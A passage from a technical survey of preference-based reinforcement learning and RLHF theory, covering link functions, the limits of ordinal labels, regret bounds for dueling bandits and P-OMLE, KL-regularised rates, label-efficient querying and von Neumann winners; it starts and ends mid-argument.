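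More outcomes would narrow that range. If s₁ beats a fourth outcome exactly as often as that outcome beats s₂, the fourth outcome's reward is halfway between those of s₁ and s₂, because equal probabilities imply equal differences in reward. With enough outcomes and exact probabilities, the learner could divide the reward range into equal steps without knowing the link. Wang and colleagues don't make this argument, but it follows from their model. The learner couldn't do anything similar with a deterministic oracle's answers.

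Without gambles, the order of the outcomes is enough, and the deterministic oracle is better because no comparison needs repeating. KL regularisation is again the exception. If the reference policy produces two responses equally often, a noise-free label shows which one is better, but the best regularised policy could still pick that response anywhere between 50% and 100% of the time.

### Trade-offs between prompts

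The problem with gambles still applies to a language model, even though the model determines its responses, because it doesn't control which prompts it receives. A change that improves its response to one prompt can worsen its response to another, and the developer then has to decide whether the gain outweighs the loss.

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) proves that no algorithm can always find the developer's preferred model from ordinal data, labels that record only which response is better. The proof uses two feasible models that differ on two prompts, with each model better on one of them. Two developers can agree about every pair of responses and still disagree about which prompt matters more. Their labels are identical, so any algorithm gives both developers the same model, which is wrong for one of them.

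The proof depends on a restricted set of models. If the set included a third model that gave the better response to both prompts, the labels would be enough to identify it as the best. Whitfill and Slocum therefore looked for cases in practice where improving one response requires worsening another. They tracked 100 validation examples while training a model with DPO and found that 27% had a higher loss than at the start. This is only suggestive, since the optimiser can also raise the loss on an example without any such trade-off.

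*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) calculates how bad the resulting model can be. The paper treats a pretrained language model as a fixed set S₀ of circuits, each of which produces one response to each query. The model maps each query in a set Q to one of |Z| internal representations, and each representation to a circuit or a random mixture of circuits. Post-training changes only these two maps. For every query and every pair of circuits, the judge reports without error which response has the higher utility. The learner has unlimited comparisons and computing power.

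Their main theorem holds for any pretrained model and any learning algorithm. For some utility function, the best model that post-training could reach has at least order √|S₀| times the expected utility of the model that the algorithm produces. This is true even if the circuits' utilities add up to 1 for each query. The general form of the bound is

min{ √|S₀|, |Q| / (√(|Q|(log|Φ| + |Z|)) + |Z|) },

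up to a constant, where Φ is the set of maps from queries to representations that the model can learn.

The short version of the theorem requires only that queries far outnumber circuits and representations, but the general form also requires the number of queries to be much larger than log|Φ|. If the model could learn every possible map, log|Φ| would be |Q| log|Z| and the bound would be trivial. This is expected, because with enough representations such a model could send each query to the circuit that the judge ranks first.

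A simple case shows where the square root comes from. Suppose the model has 100 circuits but only one representation, so it must treat all queries alike. Divide the queries into ten equal groups, each with a different best circuit. Whatever mixture the algorithm chooses, at least one group's best circuit gets a probability of 10% or less. Suppose that for queries in that group, the best circuit has a utility of 1 and every other circuit almost 0, while for all other queries each circuit has a utility of about 0.01. Always using that group's best circuit gives an average utility of 0.109, and the algorithm's mixture gives at most 0.019, so the ratio is about 5.7. The rankings would be the same if a different group's best circuit had the utility of 1 instead.

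The ratio grows with the number of circuits, but the absolute loss in this construction doesn't. With 10,000 circuits and 100 groups, the ratio is about 51 and the loss is 0.01. The loss is largest, about 0.25, with two groups, where the ratio is about 2. Most RLHF theory is about finding a policy within ε of the best, which is a limit on absolute loss, and that loss can be small even when the ratio is large. The theorem also concerns the worst utility function for each algorithm, so it doesn't predict a typical loss.

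Zhao, Dai and Awasthi expect the problem to be most serious for strategies that rarely come first but never do badly. Suppose circuit A is worth 1 on two queries and 0 on a third, while circuit C is worth 0.9 on all three. A wins two of the three comparisons, but C has the higher total, 2.7 to 2. If C were worth only 0.1 on each query, the labels would be the same, but A would be the right choice.

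Their real-world candidate for such a strategy is backtracking, where a model stops to check and correct its own reasoning. They had a language model compare two correct solutions to each of 50 problems, one with backtracking and one without, and it usually preferred the one without. But backtracking mainly helps by preventing wrong answers, and pairs of correct solutions can't show that benefit. A dataset that included cases where the direct approach failed would contain some wins for backtracking, but each would count only as much as a win for tidier writing.

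### Does choice frequency measure importance?

Noisy labels avoid these impossibility results if the Bradley–Terry model is correct. Whitfill and Slocum show that a developer who satisfies four standard axioms of rational choice ranks models by their total reward over prompts. They also show that this ranking determines the rewards up to a common scale and a separate constant for each prompt. Bradley–Terry probabilities determine the scale as well, and the remaining constants don't affect the choice of model.

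Some noise models are less informative. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi also consider a judge who prefers the first response with probability u₁/(u₁ + u₂), where u₁ and u₂ are the two utilities. Multiplying all the utilities for one query by ten changes none of these probabilities, so even exact probabilities don't show which queries matter most. Suppose one circuit wins 80% of the comparisons on the first query and 20% on the second. The utilities could be 0.8 and 0.2 on the first query and 0.02 and 0.08 on the second, which makes this circuit better. They could also be 0.08 and 0.02 on the first and 0.2 and 0.8 on the second, which makes the other circuit better. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi prove that the worst-case ratio for this judge is at least of order |S₀|. This is larger than the ratio for noise-free labels because this theorem allows the total utility to differ between queries.

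This judge fits the Bradley–Terry formula, with log u as the reward. A learner that assumes the usual logistic link would therefore recover log u and maximise the average of log u, but the goal is to maximise the average of u.

Whitfill and Slocum object to using choice frequencies even when the formula fits. Annotators will almost always reject a response with an obvious spelling mistake in favour of an otherwise identical one without it, and they will almost always reject dangerously wrong medical advice. The two frequencies are nearly the same, but the second mistake matters far more.

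Their introduction gives an example in which correcting a medical error is worth 100 and a stylistic improvement is worth 0.2. Bradley–Terry could represent that ratio of 500 only if the choice frequencies were extraordinary. If annotators preferred the better style 70% of the time, the medical correction would need a reward difference of about 420, and no annotator is that reliable. If one answer in 100 is careless, choice frequencies can show a difference of at most 4.6, and the stylistic improvement would have to win only 50.2% of the time to preserve the ratio. A preference probability may therefore be a reasonable measure of how easily people can tell which response is better but a poor measure of how much the difference matters.

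They also argue that real datasets usually contain only one label per pair, which makes the frequency for that pair impossible to recover. This objection is weaker because a reward model pools labels from many pairs.

### Asking people for the size of the difference

Whitfill and Slocum propose instead asking annotators how much they would pay to get the better response rather than the worse one. Five annotators provided more than 25,000 such judgements on responses from two existing preference datasets. The annotators stated amounts but didn't pay them, and some gave values relative to a reference improvement instead of in money. They reported that each judgement took about 6–10% longer than a plain comparison. Agreement was about 67% on a small set of examples that several people labelled.

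Whitfill and Slocum use these amounts by replacing the DPO loss with the squared error between the stated amount and the reward difference implied by the policy. On held-out judgements, this error was 55.92% lower than for a model trained with ordinary DPO only on which response was preferred.

That figure is hard to interpret because one method trained directly on the quantity used in the test and the other didn't. If DPO's predictions had the same spread as the stated amounts but were unrelated to them, a model that always predicted zero would have a 50% lower error than DPO. This is plausible, because in the main experiment on these data both methods identified the preferred response only about 51% of the time.

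Whitfill and Slocum also point out that the stated amounts don't follow a logistic distribution, which they take as evidence against Bradley–Terry. But the model requires only the noise on a single pair to be logistic, and the reward differences across pairs can have any distribution.

A smaller experiment tests their claim more directly. Annotators compared two models that differed on only three prompts and said which they preferred overall. In 401 such cases, training on stated amounts favoured the preferred model 90.27% of the time, compared with 83.29% for DPO. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, training on stated amounts was right 92% of the time. The order alone was thus enough for most decisions, but the amounts helped when it wasn't. This design was the most promising of several pilots, so the gain may be somewhat overstated.

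Another experiment roughly compares a deterministic oracle with one that returns exact reward differences. A reward model scored pairs of responses, and the learner saw either the sign of the difference between the scores or the difference itself. Training on the differences gave a 50% higher average reward, measured relative to the starting model. The experiment had no third group with labels drawn from a Bradley–Terry model, so it doesn't show how much of the gap noise alone can close.

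A developer may not need to measure the strength of preference in every comparison. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi cite a result from voting theory that adding on the order of log²|S₀| numerical scores to complete rankings keeps the worst-case ratio below a constant.

### Learning without knowing the link

Zhang and Ying's (2025) algorithm ZSPO, introduced in *Provable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with an Unknown Link Function*, estimates only whether a small random change improves the policy, without trying to recover reward differences. Their earlier policy gradient method inverts the link function to estimate how much the change improves the policy.

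In each iteration, ZSPO does the following:

1. Change the policy's parameters slightly in a random direction v.
2. Run the old and new policies D times each, and ask a judge which batch of D trajectories is better.
3. Repeat the second step N times with fresh batches.
4. Move the parameters along v if the new policy wins the majority of votes, and in the opposite direction if it loses.

This doesn't contradict Lemma 2, because the judge compares batches instead of single outcomes. The preference probability depends on the difference between the batches' average rewards, so the judge does the averaging that the learner can't do without the link.

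The size of the batch matters. Suppose B is worth 1 more than A, C is worth 5 more than B, and a gamble leads to C with probability 0.3 and to A otherwise. The gamble is worth 0.8 more than B. If a Bradley–Terry judge compares single outcomes, the gamble wins only 48.6% of the time, so a majority vote eventually picks B, however many people vote. If the judge compares the average of two outcomes with B, the gamble wins 59.1% of the time. Even a noise-free judge would then favour the gamble in 51% of cases, compared with 30% for single outcomes. (The convergence theorem assumes a smooth link, so it doesn't cover the noise-free judge.)

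Zhang and Ying assume that the link is increasing and symmetric, with a positive slope at zero, and that the value of the policy changes smoothly with its d parameters. After T iterations, the expected length of the gradient is at most

√d · Õ( √(H/T) + max{1/σ′(0), 1}/N^(1/4) + √H/D^(1/4) ).

The slope bound α doesn't appear, because the algorithm never inverts the link and needs a slope only at zero. As with their earlier method, a small gradient doesn't guarantee a policy close to the best one.

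The last term doesn't shrink as the learner collects more votes. Reducing it to order ε takes batches of about d²H²/ε⁴ trajectories. With ten parameters, one step per trajectory and ε = 0.5, that is 1,600 trajectories on each side of a single comparison, ignoring constant factors. Zhang and Ying acknowledge that people can't accurately combine that many. Under the bound, the learner needs about d³H/ε⁶ batch comparisons in total. Their earlier method needs about d⁸H³/ε¹⁰ labels to reach the same gradient length, but each label compares only two trajectories.

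They also tested ZSPO in a small simulated grid world with 100 simulated judges per comparison. When the judges followed the logistic link that the competing methods assumed, ZSPO did about as well as the best of them. When the judges followed a linear link instead, DPO and a method that first fits a reward model did much worse than they had with the logistic link. Zhang and Ying's earlier method also used the wrong link. It was slower than ZSPO but reached a similar final result, because inverting the wrong link still tends to give the right sign. All these comparisons used batches of one trajectory, so the experiment doesn't test the large batches that the theorem relies on.

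## How does the oracle change regret in online learning?

An online learner chooses which responses to compare and incurs regret for the bad ones it tries. The simplest version is the dueling bandit, which Wang and colleagues describe as preference-based reinforcement learning with a single step. In each round, the learner picks two options and the judge compares them. There is no environment to explore, so the learner only has to find out which options are better.

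### What regret counts when the learner plays two options

In *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, Wu and Sun (2023) add up the shortfalls of both options, as is usual for dueling bandits, without the factor of ½ that Schlaginhaufen and colleagues use.

Under either convention, the learner must incur regret to gain information. If there is a single best option, the only round without regret compares that option with itself. The label is then a fair coin flip and provides no information, so the learner has to include a worse option to learn anything.

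Other papers define regret more leniently. P-OMLE compares each new trajectory with the stored trajectory τ₀ but counts only the new policy's regret, so comparing a good policy with a bad reference adds no regret.

### Why sampled labels lead to regret of order √T

Suppose there are two options whose rewards differ by Δ, and the learner knows Δ but not which option is better. It compares them until its chance of being wrong is 1 in 10,000, then plays the apparent winner in both positions. Under the Bradley–Terry model, its average regret over 10,000 rounds is roughly as follows:

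| Reward difference | Preference probability | Labels needed | Regret, sampled labels | Regret, exact probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | about 50 | 26 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.525 | about 5,500 | 280 | 0.05 |
| 0.075 | 0.519 | about 9,800 | 370 | 0.04 |
| 0.01 | 0.5025 | about 550,000 | 50 | 0.005 |

The learner soon finds the better option when the difference Δ between the options is large, and its mistakes add little regret when Δ is too small to detect. Regret is greatest when Δ takes nearly all T rounds to detect. The number of labels needed grows like 1/Δ², so this Δ is of order 1/√T, and losing that much in every round gives a total regret of order √T.

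No cleverer strategy can avoid this. The standard proof compares two instances that produce similar labels:

1. In one instance, a is better than b by Δ. In the other, b is better than a by Δ.
2. Each comparison of a with b adds Δ(2σ(Δ) − 1), which is at most Δ²/2, to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between what the learner observes in the two instances. Comparing an option with itself adds nothing. After T rounds, the divergence is at most TΔ²/2.
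3. Consider the chance that the worse option fills at least half of the learner's choices. By the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, which limits how reliably anyone can tell two distributions apart, these chances for the two instances add up to at least ½ exp(−TΔ²/2).
4. Filling half of the choices with the worse option costs TΔ/2. With Δ = 1/√T, the expected regret in at least one instance is therefore at least (√T/8)e^(−1/2), or about 0.076√T.

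For T = 10,000, this gives Δ = 0.01. A learner that compares the two options in every round sees about 5,025 wins in one instance and 4,975 in the other. These counts differ by 50, which is only one standard deviation.

Step 3 fails with a probability oracle. The oracle returns 0.5025 in one instance and 0.4975 in the other, so a single answer distinguishes them. The divergence is therefore infinite, and since exp(−∞) is zero, so is the lower bound. The learner's total regret is Δ/2, from the one round in which it compared the two options. A deterministic oracle gives the same regret here because the learner needs only the order of the options.

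With more options, exact probabilities still keep regret from growing with T if the reward is linear in d features. Suppose the learner keeps every reward function that matches the answers so far, and picks the option with the highest reward relative to a fixed reference under any of them. If the answers already determine this option's relative reward, the prediction is correct and no option can be better, so the learner plays it in both positions. Otherwise, the learner compares it with the reference, and the answer adds a new direction in feature space, which can happen at most d times. If reward differences are at most H, total regret is at most dH. This bound follows from the count of exact answers derived earlier and isn't a published theorem about dueling bandits.

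### Which part of the P-OMLE bound depends on the oracle?

In full reinforcement learning, the learner also has to find out how the environment responds to its actions. Wang and colleagues prove a regret bound for P-OMLE that has a separate term for each task. For the classes of environment they focus on, the bound is of order

H√( d_𝒫 |Π| T ln(|𝒫|T/δ) ) + (H/α)√( dT ln(|𝓡|T/δ) ).

The first term is the regret from learning the environment, and the second is the regret from learning the reward from preferences. The symbols are the same as in the query bound for P-OMLE.

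The split comes from the algorithm's optimism. Let πₜ, rₜ and pₜ be the policy, reward function and environment model that it picks in round t. Unless the true reward r* and environment p* have dropped out of the candidates, the predicted advantage over τ₀ is at least as high as the true advantage of the best policy. The regret in that round is therefore at most the amount by which the prediction exceeds the true advantage of πₜ, which is

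[ V(πₜ; rₜ, pₜ) − V(πₜ; rₜ, p*) ] + E[ (rₜ(τ) − rₜ(τ₀)) − (r*(τ) − r*(τ₀)) ].

In the first bracket, the policy and reward are fixed and only the environment changes, so the bracket measures the error in the environment model. The expectation is over trajectories that πₜ produces in the true environment, so it measures only the error in the reward.

With 0/1 labels, the likelihood limits the squared errors in the predicted preference probabilities on earlier pairs to a total of about ln|𝓡|. Dividing by the smallest possible slope turns this into a total of ln|𝓡|/α² for the squared reward errors. The eluder dimension then limits how much error can appear on new trajectories, and over T rounds the sum is about (1/α)√(dT ln|𝓡|). (The theorem has an additional factor of H, which this sketch doesn't reproduce.)

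With a probability oracle, the squared errors on earlier pairs are zero. If the reward is linear, rₜ can then be wrong about at most d new trajectories, for the same reason as in the dueling bandit. Each error is at most 2H, so in expectation the whole preference term falls to at most 2dH, which does not depend on α or T. This bound is derived from the structure of the proof, and Wang and colleagues do not state it as a theorem.

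The environment term stays the same, because no comparison of two trajectories shows how likely the environment was to produce them. Total regret is therefore still of order √T. Wu and colleagues point out that ordinary reinforcement learning, where the learner observes rewards, already has a lower bound of order √T, so this rate isn't a weakness of P-OMLE.

The probability oracle can still remove most of the bound. With reward differences up to 5, 1/α² is about 22,600, so the two terms are equal only if d_𝒫|Π| ln|𝒫| is about 22,600 times as large as d ln|𝓡|, ignoring constants. Part of that imbalance comes from the worst-case treatment of the slope. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues use a tighter confidence set for the reward and get regret of order √(κd³T), where κ is 1/α, so the slope contributes a factor of about 12 instead of 150.

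The change is larger for a language model that answers single prompts. The model writes the whole response, so there are no unknown transitions and the environment term in the regret is zero. Switching from sampled labels to exact probabilities therefore reduces regret from order √T to a constant.

Wu and Sun find the same two parts in the regret of a different algorithm, preference-based Thompson sampling (PbTS). In each round, PbTS draws one reward function and one environment model at random from the learner's current beliefs and plays the best policy for that pair. Its regret, averaged over the prior, has an environment term without κ and a preference term proportional to κ√T. The derivation above also applies to this preference term.

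### Where the exponential factor comes from

Under Bradley–Terry, 1/α grows exponentially with the reward range, and so do most regret bounds. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, argue that loose analysis is only part of the reason, because many algorithms choose pairs whose labels are uninformative. These algorithms compare a response from the current policy with one from the reference policy, which may be much worse.

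For example, suppose the reference response has reward 0 and the learner must identify the better of two candidates, with rewards 8 and 10. They beat the reference with probabilities 0.99966 and 0.99995. In 10,000 comparisons with the reference, the worse candidate would lose about three times and the better one about 0.5 times on average. If the learner compared the candidates directly, the better one would win 88% of the time, and a handful of labels would probably be enough.

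The algorithm that Chen and colleagues propose, SE-POPO, therefore keeps improving the response that it compares against. It works in stages:

1. Fix a policy, called the sampler, to produce the second response in every pair. The initial sampler is the reference policy.
2. Run a subroutine called POPO for T rounds. In each round, POPO compares a response from the current policy with one from the sampler, then updates the policy. The update favours policies that fit the labels and might also have a high probability of beating the sampler.
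3. Make the resulting policy the new sampler, and repeat.

POPO optimizes preference probability instead of reward. Its regret is the shortfall in the probability of beating the sampler, which Chen and colleagues bound by about √(dT), plus a term for the KL penalty. The slope of the link function doesn't appear in the bound because the proof never converts a probability into a reward. But a policy can have low regret of this kind and still fall well short in reward. In the example, always playing the candidate with reward 8 loses only 0.0003 in probability per round, but 2 in reward.

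Replacing the sampler solves this problem. If the best response is far better than the sampler's, it wins almost every comparison, so POPO must find a policy that also wins most of them. That policy is better than the sampler by a constant amount. For a single pair, for instance, a 90% chance of winning means a reward difference of 2.2. After about R_max stages, where R_max is the reward range, the sampler is good enough that its responses are close to the policy's. Chen and colleagues prove that if a response y is at most 1 better than the sampler's response y′, then

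r(y*) − r(y) ≤ 20 R_max [ P(y* ≻ y′) − P(y ≻ y′) ],

where y* is the best response. Converting probabilities into rewards now costs a factor proportional to R_max instead of one proportional to exp(R_max). With K = ⌈R_max⌉ stages, SE-POPO finds a policy within ε of the best from

Õ( d R_max⁷ log(|𝓡|/δ)/ε² )

sampled labels. Xie and colleagues had asked in 2024 whether any algorithm could avoid the exponential dependence, and this answers their question.

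The improvement in the bound applies only to large reward ranges. R_max⁷ is smaller than exp(R_max) only when R_max is above about 21 (or close to 1), and smaller than exp(2R_max) only above about 6.6. At a range of 5, the polynomial factor is 78,125 and exp(5) is 148. The theorem also assumes that the preference probability itself is linear in d known features. A Bradley–Terry model with a linear reward doesn't usually satisfy this, so d can be much larger here than the number of reward features. (An appendix extends the result to a more general complexity measure.)

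Chen and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, with a reward model as the judge. After three rounds of training, SE-POPO had a win rate of 73.3% on prompts like those in the training set, compared with 72.4% for online DPO and 73.0% for XPO, an earlier exploration method. These gains are small, and the experiment used a simplified objective because the full one was too slow.

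Another experiment in the paper tests the choice of comparison response more directly. After three rounds, training with both responses from the current policy gave a win rate of 91.2% against the initial model, and taking one response from the initial model gave 89.4%. According to the text, the average rewards differed much more than the win rates, as the theory predicts. But for the third round, the table lists a lower average reward with both responses from the current policy (−2.63) than with one from the initial model (−0.02). These two entries are probably swapped, since the main results list −0.02 for online DPO after three rounds.

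With a probability oracle, the learner would not need to keep improving the sampler. The oracle would return 0.99966 and 0.99995 for the two candidates, and the learner could recover both rewards from these probabilities if they were accurate enough.

### Why KL regularisation gives faster rates with the same labels

Whether regret is of order √T depends both on the labels being binary and on how much regret a small error in the estimated reward causes.

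Without regularisation, the learner picks the response with the highest estimated reward. If its estimate of the difference between two rewards is off by 0.1, it may pick the worse response and lose almost 0.1 in reward. With a KL penalty, the best policy chooses among responses at random, with probabilities that change smoothly with the reward. For two responses that the reference policy produces equally often, an error of e in the estimated reward difference lowers the regularised objective by at most ηe²/8. With η = 1, an error of 0.1 lowers the objective by at most 0.00125, and an error of 0.01 by at most a hundredth of that.

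Zhao and colleagues prove this in general. If Δ(x,a) is the error in the estimated reward, the learned policy falls short of the optimal regularised policy by at most

η E[ Δ(x,a)² ],

where the expectation is over responses from a policy between the two. The objective is flat at its maximum, so the term proportional to the error vanishes and only the squared error remains. Earlier analyses missed this because they bounded the loss by the average size of the error. After n labels, the squared error is of order 1/n, so the loss is of order η/n instead of 1/√n.

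The two instances from the lower-bound proof show the same effect. With Δ = 0.01 and T = 10,000, a learner that picks a and b equally often, and never finds out which is better, has an ordinary regret of 50. With η = 1, its total regularised regret is at most 0.125, because the best regularised policies for the two instances are so similar that failing to tell the instances apart adds little regret.

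To use this, Zhao and colleagues collect labels in two stages. First, the learner collects labels for about η²D²e^B pairs of responses from the reference policy, where D measures how well that policy covers the relevant responses and B bounds the reward. This makes the estimated reward accurate to within about 1/η everywhere, so the resulting policy gives each response roughly the right probability. The learner then collects labels for about ηe^B/ε pairs from this intermediate policy and fits the reward again. Both counts omit logarithmic factors that depend on the class of reward functions. Coverage affects only the first stage, so for small ε it has a negligible effect on the total number of labels.

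Their analysis also includes a useful comparison of oracles. When the learner receives noisy numerical ratings instead of comparisons, the same kind of algorithm needs ηB²/ε ratings in the second stage. The rate in ε is the same, and only the factor for the reward range changes, from e^B to B². The lower bounds for the two kinds of feedback are also identical, of order

min( η log N/ε, log N/ε² ),

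where N measures the size of the reward class.

Regularisation stops helping once the first expression in the minimum reaches the second. For ε = 0.001 and η = 10, the first is 10,000 log N and the second is 1,000,000 log N. They become equal at η = 1,000, where the penalty is too weak to help. If the goal is the highest possible reward and the penalty is only a tool, η has to grow roughly like 1/ε to keep the penalty from distorting the learner's choice. The number of labels is then of order 1/ε² again.

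Online, a loss of order 1/t in round t adds up to order log T. Wu and colleagues prove such a bound for a simple greedy algorithm. In each round, it takes one response from the policy that is optimal for the current estimates and one from the reference policy, observes a 0/1 label, and refits by maximum likelihood. The regret is at most of order

e^η d log(N_𝓡 T/δ),

where d is again an eluder dimension and N_𝓡 the number of candidate reward functions. They prove a bound of the same form for the general preference model, which improves on the √T implied by the earlier results of Ye and colleagues.

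Greedy methods usually fail in bandit problems because an early mistake can stop the learner from ever trying a good option again. Here, every candidate policy gives each response a probability within a factor of e^η of the reference policy's, so the learner keeps trying every response that the reference policy produces and doesn't need an exploration bonus.

With a weak penalty, this guarantee has little practical value. At η = 10, e^η log T is larger than √T until T reaches about 350 billion. The offline results, which need order 1/ε labels, have similar constants. For a Bradley–Terry judge, the number of labels needed includes the factor 6η exp(2η + 1), which is about 120 at η = 1 and 1.8 million at η = 5. In simulations with six possible responses and η = 1, greedy sampling did almost as well as methods with an exploration bonus, but e^η is only 2.7 in that setting.

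The logarithmic bound also depends on Wu and colleagues' choice not to count the reference policy's responses toward regret. For two responses whose rewards differ by 1, with η = 1 and a reference policy that picks them equally often, the reference policy falls 0.12 short of the optimum per round on the regularised objective. If regret included those responses, as it does in a dueling bandit, it would grow linearly.

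With a linear reward and exact probabilities, the estimates can be wrong only in rounds that add a new direction, so the expected regularised regret would again be at most a constant, which depends on d and η. This bound is also a derivation. The improvement is much smaller here because the constant replaces log T rather than √T. Between 10,000 and 100 million rounds, √T grows from 100 to 10,000, while ln T grows only from 9 to 18.

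### Asking for fewer labels

Most of these algorithms use a label in every round. Using fewer labels would save the judge's time, but Wu and Sun cite a lower bound by Sekhari and colleagues (2023) on how many are needed. If an algorithm always keeps its regret to order T^(1−β), then on some problem it needs at least order T^(2β) labels.

The exponents follow from the two-option example. To keep regret to order T^(1−β), the learner has to detect any reward difference larger than about T^(−β), since missing one would add T × T^(−β) to the regret. Detecting a difference of Δ takes order 1/Δ² labels, which is T^(2β) when Δ = T^(−β). For a million rounds and ignoring constants, a regret of 1,000 requires a million labels, but a regret of about 32,000 requires only 1,000.

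Wu and Sun's algorithm PR-LSVI matches this trade-off. It works in linear environments, where both the reward and the transition probabilities are linear in known features. Each round has four steps:

1. Fit the reward weights to the labels collected so far, and add random noise that is larger in directions with little data.
2. Compute the best policy for the noisy estimates, and run it alongside the policy from the previous round.
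3. Draw pairs of reward functions at random from the same noisy distribution, and calculate how much they disagree, on average, about the reward difference between the two trajectories.
4. Ask the judge only if this disagreement is larger than a threshold ε.

The random noise replaces the optimistic search in earlier methods, which was computationally intractable even with finitely many states and actions. Comparing with the previous policy is useful because two runs of the same policy become more similar as the policy becomes deterministic. It also simplifies the analysis because the comparison policies are the learner's own policies delayed by one round, so their regret is nearly the same as the learner's.

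The number of labels is at most Õ(d⁴γ⁴/ε²), with γ² = κ + B², where B bounds the length of the weight vector. Setting ε = T^(−β) gives the optimal exponents, but the factor d⁴γ⁴ is very large. With ten features, κ = 150, B = 5 and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 3 × 10¹⁰ labels, ignoring logarithmic factors, so it guarantees fewer labels than rounds only when there are more rounds than that. Wu and Sun acknowledge that the dependence on quantities other than T may be loose.

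Schlaginhaufen and colleagues reduce the number of labels by choosing the most informative pairs from a batch. Their algorithm collects pairs of trajectories without querying the judge until the potential information in the batch has grown by a fixed factor 1 + C. They measure information by the determinant of the sum of the outer products of the feature differences. The algorithm then repeatedly adds the pair that increases this determinant most to its list of queries, and it can add the same pair several times. It stops as soon as the list contains as much information as one label on every pair.

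The regret bound grows by a factor of √(1 + C), and the judge can answer each batch of queries in parallel. The number of batches is at most about (d/ln(1 + C)) ln(1 + TL²H²/(λd)), where L bounds the length of the feature vectors, H is the effective length of a trajectory and λ is a regularisation constant. With d = 10, C = 1, L = 1, H = 10, T = 10,000 and λ close to 1, the limit is about 166 batches, which would average 60 candidate pairs each.

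The lower bound still applies, so in the worst case this algorithm also needs order T labels to achieve regret of order √T. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues expect typical problems to be easier. In a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, their method did about as well as learning from the true reward, with far fewer labels than the version that collected a label for every pair. The simulator's reward function supplied the preferences, so the experiment doesn't show how the method would work with human judges.

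They also analyse a version for learners that care only about the final policy. It ignores the estimated reward while exploring and chooses policies for purely random reward weights. Its regret can grow linearly, but after T rounds it outputs a policy within about √(κd³/T) of the best. This guarantee may be more relevant in a simulator, where bad trajectories are harmless.

KL regularisation reduces the regret from skipping labels. After n labels, the loss per round is of order η/n, so a learner that stops asking after √T labels has a total regularised regret of order η√T, ignoring the other constants. Over a million rounds with η = 1, the learner needs 1,000 labels for a regret of about 1,000. The unregularised problem can require a million labels for the same regret. Wu and colleagues don't discuss this result, but it follows from their offline bound. With a probability oracle and a linear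 reward, there is no trade-off between labels and regret, because d answers are enough for any number of rounds.

The table lists the main bounds and omits logarithmic factors except where they determine the rate. "Derived" marks results that follow from the arguments above but aren't published theorems.

| Setting | Oracle | Regret or sample bound | Dependence on α | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
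| Two options | Sampled labels | Regret at least 0.076√T | None | Derived by the standard argument |
| Two options | Exact probabilities | Regret at most Δ/2 | None | Derived |
| Dueling bandit, linear reward | Exact probabilities | Regret at most dH | None | Derived |
| P-OMLE, Wang and colleagues | Sampled labels | Environment term of order √T, plus (H/α)√(dT ln∣𝓡∣) | 1/α in the preference term | Proved |
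| P-OMLE, linear reward | Exact probabilities | Environment term of order √T, plus at most 2dH | None | Derived |
| Linear environments, Wu and Sun | Sampled labels | Regret of order T^(1−β) with order T^(2β) labels, for β up to ½ | About 1/√α in the √T term of the regret, 1/α² in the labels | Proved |
| Linear reward, Schlaginhaufen and colleagues | Sampled labels | Regret of order √(d³T/α) | 1/√α | Proved |
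| Large reward range, Chen and colleagues | Sampled labels | dR_max⁷/ε² labels | R_max⁷ replaces the exponential factor | Proved |
| KL-regularised, two stages, Zhao and colleagues | Sampled labels | e^B(η²D² + η/ε) labels | e^B, which is of order 1/α | Proved |
| KL-regularised, greedy, Wu and colleagues | Sampled labels | Regret of order e^η d log T | Constant, because rewards lie between 0 and 1 | Proved |
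| KL-regularised, linear reward | Exact probabilities | Regret bounded by a constant that depends on d and η | None | Derived |

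## What do methods without a reward function need from the oracle?

Most of the bounds so far depend on the link function, but the general preference model has neither a link function nor rewards. The learner works directly with the preference probabilities, usually by averaging them into win rates, and this changes what it needs from the oracle.

### A cycle and its von Neumann winner

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. Response a beats b with probability 0.9, b beats c with probability 0.7, and c beats a with probability 0.6. These preferences form a cycle, so no single response is best.

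Theorists treat this as a game between two policies. Each policy produces a response, and the payoff is the probability that the judge prefers the response from the first policy:

J(π, π′) = E[ P(y ≻ y′ | x) ], with y drawn from π and y′ from π′.

The first player tries to maximize this number and the second tries to minimize it. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by switching policies. Because the game is symmetric, both players can use the same policy at equilibrium, and that policy is the von Neumann winner. In the example, it picks a with probability 2/7, b with probability 1/7 and c with probability 4/7. Each of the three responses beats it exactly half the time.

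The duality gap measures how far a policy is from this standard:

gap(π) = max J(π₁, π) − min J(π, π₂),

where the maximum and the minimum are over all opponents π₁ and π₂. A policy that picks the three responses equally often loses to a 60% of the time, so its gap is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The von Neumann winner has a gap of zero.

A deterministic oracle isn't enough to find the winner. If it always named the majority's choice, the learner would know only that a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. The learner would then have no basis for favoring any of the three responses, so it would pick each a third of the time. It needs either the probabilities or labels sampled from them.

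It is hard to tell how common such cycles are in real data. Ye and colleagues trained the same Llama 3 model once as a Bradley–Terry reward model and once as a preference model that reads both responses together. On the reasoning questions of RewardBench, the preference model chose the better response 94.8% of the time and the reward model 87.8%. In the other three categories, they differed by less than two points. The advantage in reasoning may have nothing to do with cycles, since a correct solution clearly ranks above a wrong one. A model that reads both responses may find the mistake more easily.

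### Which uses of a probability can a label replace?

Let p be the preference probability of a pair. A label is 1 with probability p, so if an algorithm applies some function g to a single label, the average result is p·g(1) + (1 − p)·g(0). This is a straight line in p. An algorithm that uses p linearly can therefore put a 0/1 label in its place and still be right on average. The label adds variance of p(1 − p), which is at most ¼ and averages out over many samples. (Unbiased soft labels work with the cross-entropy loss for the same reason.)

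By contrast, no rule that uses a fixed number of labels can estimate a logit without bias. The average of any rule based on m labels is a polynomial in p of degree at most m, and the logit isn't a polynomial because it is unbounded as p approaches 0 or 1.

The learner can get around this by letting the number of labels vary. Suppose it keeps asking until it has seen both answers, with the first 1 on query N and the first 0 on query M. Then

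(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M−1)) − (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(N−1))

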